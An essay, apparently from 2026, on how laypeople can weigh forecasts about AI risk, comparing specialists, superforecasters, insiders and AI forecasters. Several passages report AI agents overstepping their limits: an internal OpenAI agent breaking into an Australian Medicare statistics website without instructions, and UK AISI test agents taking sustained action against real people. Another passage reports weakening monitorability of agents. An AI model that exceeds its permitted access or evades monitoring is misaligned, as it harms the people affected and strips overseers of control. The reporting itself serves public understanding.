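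Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote an essay in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, predicting what each year up to 2026 would look like. By their account, his predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social effects were not even in the right direction overall, as he conceded. One would expect this pattern if predicting the pace of the technology and predicting society's response take different kinds of knowledge, but one forecaster cannot establish a rule, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose an example that suits their argument.

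Their claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, has held up less well. If true, it would give society time to respond after each release. But in October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warned that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during tests, before any customer was involved. The claim can still hold if "deployment" includes the moment when a company first connects a model to the internet for its own purposes, but then outsiders may not know that deployment has begun.

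Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists writing about how societies absorb technology, so Ballantyne's warning applies to them too. Historians and economists who study how earlier inventions spread would be better judges of that part of their argument.

### What security specialists know about control

At least two professions study the control of AI. Alignment researchers study why a model attempts something its makers did not intend, and security specialists study whether the attempt succeeds. Security specialists have decades of feedback about computer systems, because intruders exploit the flaws that specialists miss.

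When Hall interviewed him, Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits judged the past incidents but not the future of AI. Ballantyne recommends answering only the part of a question that one can, as Dinaburg did.

Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne went a little further, saying of 10,000 coordinated agents that a sufficiently motivated and smart collective "will figure out a way". She knows how defences fail under constant attack, but how well so many agents can work together is partly a machine-learning question, and the AI companies have more evidence about it than she does.

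In August 2026 OpenAI released an open letter calling for collective action on cyberdefence. Hall reports that more than 100 organisations signed it, including Anthropic, Trail of Bits and HackerOne. Firms that build AI agents and firms that defend against them can therefore agree on what to do next without agreeing on the long-term future of AI. Their agreement is a good reason to believe that present defences need improvement.

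### What the companies know before everyone else

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. The Australian public learned of the breach 14 weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

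OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, Australian time, the company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). His government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

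Coxon resigned on 8 September and Marcus replied on 10 September. While readers were deciding which of them to believe, some people at OpenAI, and almost nobody else, knew that an agent had broken into a government website without instructions to do so. The breach did little damage and doesn't show that Coxon was right about extinction, but it is relevant to the control question, which outsiders had to answer without knowing about it.

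Not all insiders had the evidence either. Coxon had already moved to Anthropic by June, so he probably knew no more about OpenAI's agent than Marcus did. Employees of one AI company are outsiders to the others, and they may not hear about every incident at their own. OpenAI itself may have been unaware of the breach for up to eight weeks. A layperson who hears that an insider has "seen things" should ask what that person's job gave them access to.

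Unreleased models create a similar problem for judging capability. A professor who tests the public version of ChatGPT is studying a different system from an internal agent without the same safeguards, and may honestly report much better behaviour than the company's staff have seen. The hidden evidence could also be reassuring. A company might have unpublished test results showing that a new safeguard works very well, in which case outsiders would be too worried. Outsiders can't tell whether hidden evidence is reassuring or alarming just from knowing that it exists.

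### Outsiders with access

Some outside organisations can examine models that the public cannot. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, often before their release. METR, a nonprofit, also assesses AI companies' systems. Neither sells a frontier model, so a layperson can learn something about unreleased models from them without relying on a company's own description.

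In May 2026 the institute correctly predicted that people would probably find AI systems harder to oversee unless somebody intervened. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that the institute's tests before release have since shown a weakening in many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving AI agent, some of them faster than it had anticipated. The institute both made the prediction and judged the result, so confirmation from another tester would strengthen the evidence. Taylor and colleagues also state plainly that alignment is not solved. Hubinger and Jakub Pachocki had said much the same from inside the companies, and a government team with no shares in those companies now agrees with them.

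The testers still depend on the companies. UK AISI says it works in partnership with industry and does not seek to impose requirements on developers, and METR has no legal power to demand anything. A company can decide which version of a model to hand over and for how long, and UK AISI did not get one of Anthropic's recent models before release. Many testers also trained in the same field as the insiders, and some, like Benton, used to work with them, so they are less independent of the insiders than they might seem from having separate employers.

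Outsiders with access to a model also know much less about it than the company does. Suppose an agent does something seriously wrong once in a million runs. Testers who run it 10,000 times have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. A company that searches the records of a billion runs should find about a thousand cases. No test of a finished model would have uncovered the Medicare breach, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records of what an internal agent had done in June. To find out about such incidents, outsiders would need the right to inspect those records, or a law requiring companies to report incidents promptly. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

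Outside testers can have accidents too. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test at the institute in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute reported this in August and paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had restricted the agents' internet access further and begun to monitor tests as they ran. Its candour counts in its favour by Elizabeth Anderson's standard of accountability. The accident also shows that it is not only companies in a hurry to sell these agents that have trouble controlling them.

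These organisations do the most to reduce the need to trust the companies on capability, where a tester can run the model and publish a result. They help somewhat with control. They can do little about pace, because testing the model a company hands over doesn't reveal its plans for the next one. A tester at the institute who gives a probability of human extinction is, like Hubinger and Marcus, making a judgement that depends on fields outside their expertise, and a layperson should again ask who has checked the biology and the politics.

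## Do specialists forecast better than skilled generalists?

Researchers have tested forecasts about elections, wars and epidemics for about forty years, and their results support the theory that skilled generalists forecast better than specialists less firmly than its admirers tend to assume. A layperson might prefer generalists on AI risk because nobody specializes in everything an AI catastrophe would involve, and a widely read superforecaster might combine the biology, politics and computer science better than someone who knows only one of them well.

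### How to score a forecast

A forecast that something "could" happen can never turn out wrong, so researchers ask for probabilities and compare them with what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

N is the number of events, p is the probability the forecaster gave to each one, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In this invented example, Anna and Ben each forecast two events.

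| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The government wins the election (it does) | 70% | 100% |
| The central bank raises interest rates (it does not) | 20% | 60% |
| Squared gaps | 0.09 and 0.04 | 0 and 0.36 |
| **Brier score** | **0.065** | **0.18** |

Ben was exactly right about the election and only slightly on the wrong side of 50 per cent about interest rates. His score is still almost three times as bad as Anna's, because squaring gives more weight to one large miss than to several small ones. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would score 0.25.

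Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100 per cent to sound decisive.

Comparing two people's Brier scores is fair only if they answered the same questions or equally hard ones, since anyone can get a near-perfect score on easy questions. Brier scores also barely distinguish between small probabilities. Suppose a type of disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and one forecaster always says 1 per cent while another always says 0.1 per cent. In the long run, their average scores will differ by less than 0.0001, despite the tenfold difference between their forecasts.

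### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock heard renowned Cold War experts contradict one another and dismiss every counterargument. People following the AI dispute now have a similar experience. To test the experts, Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years from 284 of them, who averaged more than 12 years' experience, according to *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019).

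In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how Tetlock tested experts' forecasts. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or higher, and the expert divided ten points among them. Tetlock then measured calibration and discrimination. Experts are well calibrated if, for example, about 10 per cent of the events they rate at 10 per cent happen. They discriminate well if they give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. An expert who avoids favouring any outcome can be well calibrated without making useful forecasts.

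*Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than a rule that gave each of three outcomes an equal chance, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everybody. Experts with more experience did no better than the rest, and experts forecasting in their own field did no better than those forecasting outside it.

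Tetlock's study included no skilled amateurs, though many people remember it as a victory for amateurs. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence on experts and forecasters in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), and Leech later went back to Tetlock's book. He found that the "dilettantes" who matched the specialists had doctorates and were forecasting outside their exact field. The real novices were Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts.

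Collins reports that the economist Bryan Caplan thinks the questions also made random guessing, Tetlock's "chimpanzee", look better. Tetlock had already chosen three sensible outcomes, so a random guess could not predict that an economy would grow by a million per cent. Experts know enough to avoid such mistakes, but they got no credit for it.

The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on their credentials. Those Tetlock called hedgehogs applied one big idea to every subject, often called events certain or impossible, and did much worse than random guessing. Those he called foxes drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more. They did better than random guessing and sometimes better than a rule that predicted more of the same. When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59 per cent of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 19 per cent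 for hedgehogs.

A layperson can listen for the difference between hedgehogs and foxes without knowing any computer science. Someone who explains every piece of AI news by the same idea, such as certain doom or corporate hype, sounds like a hedgehog. But a group of hedgehogs can forecast much better than its individual members. The hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' average, because many of the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out.

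Foxes were more prone than other experts to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, then asked again after dividing the future into many scenarios involving elections, a referendum and an economic downturn. The probabilities of all the scenarios should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 158 per cent, and 209 per cent among foxes. People who can picture many ways for something to happen tend to give each one too much weight. Readers of a long scenario such as "AI 2027" could easily make this mistake, and so could a doubter who pictures many separate ways for people to stop a dangerous machine.

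### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament in which five teams competed to forecast political and economic events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and tested ways to improve their forecasts. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. The participants knew more about politics than the general population and were more intelligent on average.

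Each year the Good Judgment Project called the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Most of them stayed in the top 2 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Luck alone would have kept only about one in 50 of them there the next year, so much of their success must have come from something more lasting. The teams may explain part of it, since Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy.

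The best forecasters also spent more time thinking about each question and revised their answers more often. Superforecasters are therefore specialists of a kind, who have practised forecasting as seriously as virologists have studied viruses.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent?

The project is best known for the claim that its superforecasters were 30 per cent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read secret reports. If that were true, it would encourage outsiders in the AI dispute by suggesting that careful people with only public information can beat insiders with access to secrets.

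The figure appeared in a November 2013 *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who had seen leaked results. Later writers usually cited a paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which circulated as an unpublished draft in 2015. But Goldstein's team analysed forecasts from August 2013 to May 2014, so their finished analysis can't have been the column's source.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the analysts' forecasts with those of the project's volunteers. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. The volunteers stated their probabilities directly, and an algorithm combined them, giving more weight to people with better records and pushing the result towards 0 or 100 per cent. On a version of the Brier score, the volunteers' combined forecast scored 0.15, about 35 per cent lower than the analysts' market at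 0.23.

Leech and Yagudin found that this comparison does not support the popular claim. The winning forecast combined the answers of thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that Goldstein had not tested the superforecasters separately. Different methods of combining forecasts probably also explain part of the gap. When volunteers traded on their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, but a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

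The analysts also may not have been forecasting in their own fields. Christian Ruhl, a forecasting researcher who commented on the review, imagines an expert on the Horn of Africa guessing the price of the rouble as a break from work. But the analysts who traded may have been better forecasters than average. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is* (2019) points out that they were a small group of volunteers who probably liked forecasting.

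The 30 per cent claim therefore can't show that outsiders beat insiders or that secret information is useless. Ruhl does mention experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. An AI company employee could make the same mistake about an unreleased test result, and so could a reader who hears that the employee has seen one.

Leech and Yagudin searched for other studies comparing good forecasters with experts and found surprisingly few. They are 99 per cent confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95 per cent confident that they beat simple statistical models, but much less sure that they beat experts. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study compared a large group of forecasters with a large group of experts, and the forecasters were about 3 per cent better. The Forecasting Research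 Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate in the XPT, a 2022 tournament about threats to humanity.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the studies in the review included no superforecasters. He is right, but this leaves his company with less evidence that superforecasters beat experts. He would rather combine the two groups than have them compete, which seems sensible if each knows something the other doesn't.

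### Experts and laypeople on COVID-19

Specialists clearly forecast better than the public in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople to predict four numbers as of the end of the year. The table gives each group's median answer. Its "numerate laypeople" are the quarter of laypeople who did best on a test of numerical skill.

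| | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | about 6.4 million |
| UK deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Worldwide deaths per 1,000 infections | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |

The outcomes in the last three rows are estimates, because nobody counted every infection. The experts were closest on all four questions, and far closer on infections, where the laypeople's median was about 25 times too low. But the experts expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred, and did only slightly better on that question than laypeople who were good with numbers.

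Recchia and colleagues also asked everyone to give, for each question, a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the true answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges should contain about three of the four answers. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 on average, the numerate laypeople's 0.7 and all laypeople's 0.5. Experts and laypeople were both overconfident, but the experts much less so. A layperson who had to choose in April 2020 should have preferred the experts' numbers but treated their ranges as too narrow.

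The experts in Recchia and colleagues' study were mostly statisticians and mathematical modellers who had responded to an appeal on social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. More important for AI, the researchers compared them with the public, not with superforecasters. The results show that specialist knowledge helped, but a skilled generalist who had read the same epidemiology might have done as well.

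*Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that British healthcare workers made better predictions than other people in March 2020 but still badly underestimated the pandemic. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises studies comparing people's forecasts with those of mathematical models. People tended to predict cases better, but a combination of models predicted COVID-19 deaths better, even when the comparison included only self-described experts.

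### When to trust an expert's judgement

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a joint paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, explains why some experts judge so much better than others. The two had disagreed about experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people such as firefighters, whose quick decisions were often right. They agreed that an expert's intuition is trustworthy only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular, so that the same signs tend to come before the same results, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn those signs.

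Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they predict tomorrow's weather, because they make explicit predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right. Gardner and Tetlock rank them with professional bridge players among the best-calibrated groups studied. But they also wrote in 2011 that forecasts more than a week ahead were no better than a coin toss, so a forecaster's accuracy about tomorrow is no reason to trust their forecast for next month.

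In most of Tetlock's study, political experts were forecasting events such as revolutions and wars, which seldom follow a regular pattern, and they had no feedback to learn from because nobody scored pundits' predictions. The IARPA tournament gave forecasters feedback by asking precise questions and publishing scores, which probably helped the best volunteers improve. The COVID-19 experts had some regularity to work with, because epidemics follow known mathematics for a while. But none of them had practised forecasting a pandemic of that kind, and the outcome depended heavily on how governments and the public responded.

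A first-of-its-kind catastrophe meets neither condition, because there are no past cases to learn from. Even ordinary changes can take too long for anyone to learn from them. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts about national borders and nuclear powers that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Researchers could not score some of them until 2022.

Superforecasters are no better placed than AI researchers in this respect. They have practised mostly on near-term events, where predicting little change usually scores well. A forecaster who always does so can have an excellent record and still miss the first event of a new kind.

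Superforecasters also like to start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened, but people can disagree about what kind of event an AI catastrophe would be. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, so a doubter can start near zero. Someone more worried can start much higher by arguing that more capable species have often driven out less capable ones. A good Brier score on elections doesn't show which comparison is right.

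Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so a forecast that fails their conditions can still rest on a good argument. An engineer can calculate that a new type of bridge will collapse without having seen one fall, and other engineers can check the calculation. Nobody can check a feeling that the risk of extinction is about 10 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent. A layperson should give much less weight to a forecaster's feeling of this kind than to the same forecaster's predictions about things they have practised predicting, such as whether a safeguard will stop a present-day model.

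### AI systems as forecasters

Laypeople can now get a skilled generalist's opinion from an AI system instead of hiring a forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

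Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the project's index, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Answering 50 per cent to everything would score 50, and perfect foresight would score 100, so even the best forecasters, human or machine, are still far from perfect. Someone could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to each of a series of events that all then happened, which would be a Brier score of about 0.097.

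Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the result, but it also has some good arguments. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems are answering new questions now. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the institute itself says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising.

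Good Judgment also complains that many questions suit machines because the answers depend on large amounts of data, such as sports results and temperatures. It suspects that some AI systems mostly copy the prediction-market prices they can see. Forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, where 1 is a perfect match. The suspicion is reasonable, but Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market price by August. So neither the superforecasters nor the machines had shown that they knew more than the market on these questions.

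In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch asks for a contest in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a similar contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. With the gap now so small, it is fair to say that AI systems have about matched very good human forecasters on short-term questions, though Hatch says that Metaculus professionals differ from Good Judgment's superforecasters, who have their own selection process and work in teams.

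AI systems have not shown the same skill on other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that researchers still expect them to do worse than the best people on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a particular party won an election. Anyone deciding what to do about AI has to ask many conditional questions, including whether a pause in training would make a catastrophe less likely.

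Alexander had tried two AI forecasters himself in July. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he describes asking them for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by checks on data centres. Their estimates were 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent. People who share his worries were putting a great deal of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his view of the world.

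He may well be right about the treaty, since the systems have been shown to be accurate mainly on nearer and more ordinary events. The same doubt would apply to a forecast he liked. Most AI forecasters also run on models such as ChatGPT and Claude, so a layperson who asks one about extinction is usually relying on a model made by the companies whose judgement is in dispute.

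## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been most accurate?

Researchers have been collecting forecasts of AI progress by specific dates since at least 2016, and many of those dates have now passed. In the last few years, nearly everyone underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI specialists did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies overestimated it, either slightly or by a lot, depending on which leaders one counts.

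### How the XPT compared experts with superforecasters

The most careful comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, swaps the sizes of the two groups, but her own table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80.

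The organisers spent about six months defining the questions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that they did this because earlier writers had meant anything by AI risk from people finding AI annoying to human extinction, so their numbers could not be compared (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

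Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone argued again and revised their answers. Most people spent dozens of hours on this, according to Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written reasons that helped other people forecast better. They could not wait to see whether forecasts for dates after 2030 came true, so for those they rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would say. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much, despite these incentives and four months of discussion. The two sides still disagreed, most notably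 on extinction, so their forecasts can be compared as two distinct sets.

Only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions, and they were volunteers. One call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry about threats to humanity. The AI experts may therefore have expected faster progress than AI researchers in general did.

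### A tie overall and a gap on AI

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That is roughly the gap between the middle person in a field of 100 and someone seven places higher.

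Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked about 97th out of 100 in the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two rules that need no expertise: predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

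The groups differed much more on AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| Test of AI | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
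| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts did better on all four questions, but still not well. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6 per cent has a Brier score of about 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3 per cent has a score of 0.95, where lower is better. A forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

The four results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because two of the tests are of mathematics and language models improving faster than expected could explain all four results. The experts gave each outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would show that they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. Given the overlap, the true figure is probably much closer to 3 than to 65.

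The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but only tied with them overall, because most of the questions were about other topics and the experts did worse on some of those. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

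Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on hydrogen, where it wasn't. The AI experts may have been more accurate because they knew more about AI, or because people tend to expect a lot from the technology they study. We can't tell which from four benchmarks in a period of fast progress.

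### Other tests from before 2024

AI experts and superforecasters had both already underestimated AI progress in a separate experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked their forecasts of scores on MATH and other benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Scores reached levels that both groups had thought very unlikely, and superforecasters at the company Hypermind missed by the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This is surprising because superforecasters are supposed to be unusually good at learning from their mistakes.

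Lack of formal expertise can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt, a specialist in AI, made forecasts that were among the best calibrated, but so did the crowd at Metaculus, which anyone can join. Many Metaculus users follow AI closely as a hobby, which may have been more useful here than the superforecasters' record on elections.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked 69 questions that Metaculus users had answered for prize money. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated how fast computing power and the number of research papers would grow. Across all the questions, their forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow. Prieto doubts that some of the measures are good indicators of AI progress, such as the power of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Even so, looking only at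 benchmarks would probably exaggerate how badly forecasters misjudged AI as a whole.

AI researchers also did well on an earlier set of questions. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, they predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, playing Angry Birds and writing a high-school essay. Looking back in 2023, Alexander judged that the researchers had, on the whole, got the pace "just right".

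### Forecasts since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about AI every month. The panel keeps answering new questions, so its mistakes show up within months instead of years.

One expert forecast proved too low almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 per cent of the hardest problems on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that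 earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them. The jump was therefore less dramatic than it sounds, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

In this survey, as in earlier LEAP surveys, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions. For example, the median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public. Where experts and superforecasters clearly differ, experts usually expect more progress.

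In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it a little. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted within six months took six to 18 months.

The clearest surprise was in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of them by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. His 2026 forecast was higher than most of the panel's. AI solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

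Todd thinks he was wrong partly because he misread the shape of progress. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. A forecaster who expects two more points every six months will predict 10 per cent after another 18 months. If the score is doubling, it will reach 32 per cent instead. Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so a forecast of continued doubling eventually fails too, but by then AI has solved most of the benchmark's problems.

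Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (the current monthly rate times 12) to be $90 billion at the end of 2026. By July it was already $100 billion. Even "AI 2027", a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

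Todd rates "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts overall, because the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario described. An independent estimate would be stronger evidence. The forecast is hard to credit to either insiders or outsiders, because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, learned the field partly at OpenAI but left before writing it.

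Todd has a stake in the result too. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would arrive by 2030. Critics accused him of believing company hype, and he can answer them with a finding that almost everyone was too cautious. But he admits embarrassing errors, and he now thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Critics can also check the benchmark scores and revenues he cites, though his overall ranking of the groups depends more on which forecasts he chose.

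### Famous problems in mathematics

AI researchers' forecasts about original mathematics have been among their least accurate. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054.

AI took less than two years. Todd reports that in September 2026 it seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, though full validation could take several years. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks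 every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late, so it hardly matters that a strict reader might take this guidance to mean the AI did not solve the problem by itself. The median also does not show the wide range of opinion, since half of the respondents gave an earlier date, some perhaps much earlier.

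Experts outside the survey did little better. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. Few people predicted the breakthroughs, but Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, which should lower a reader's confidence in his forecasts of what AI can do, though one mistake is weak evidence about the rest of his record.

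### A group that was nearly right

Some forecasters predicted most of this. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict where AI would be at the end of the year, and 421 answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
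| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
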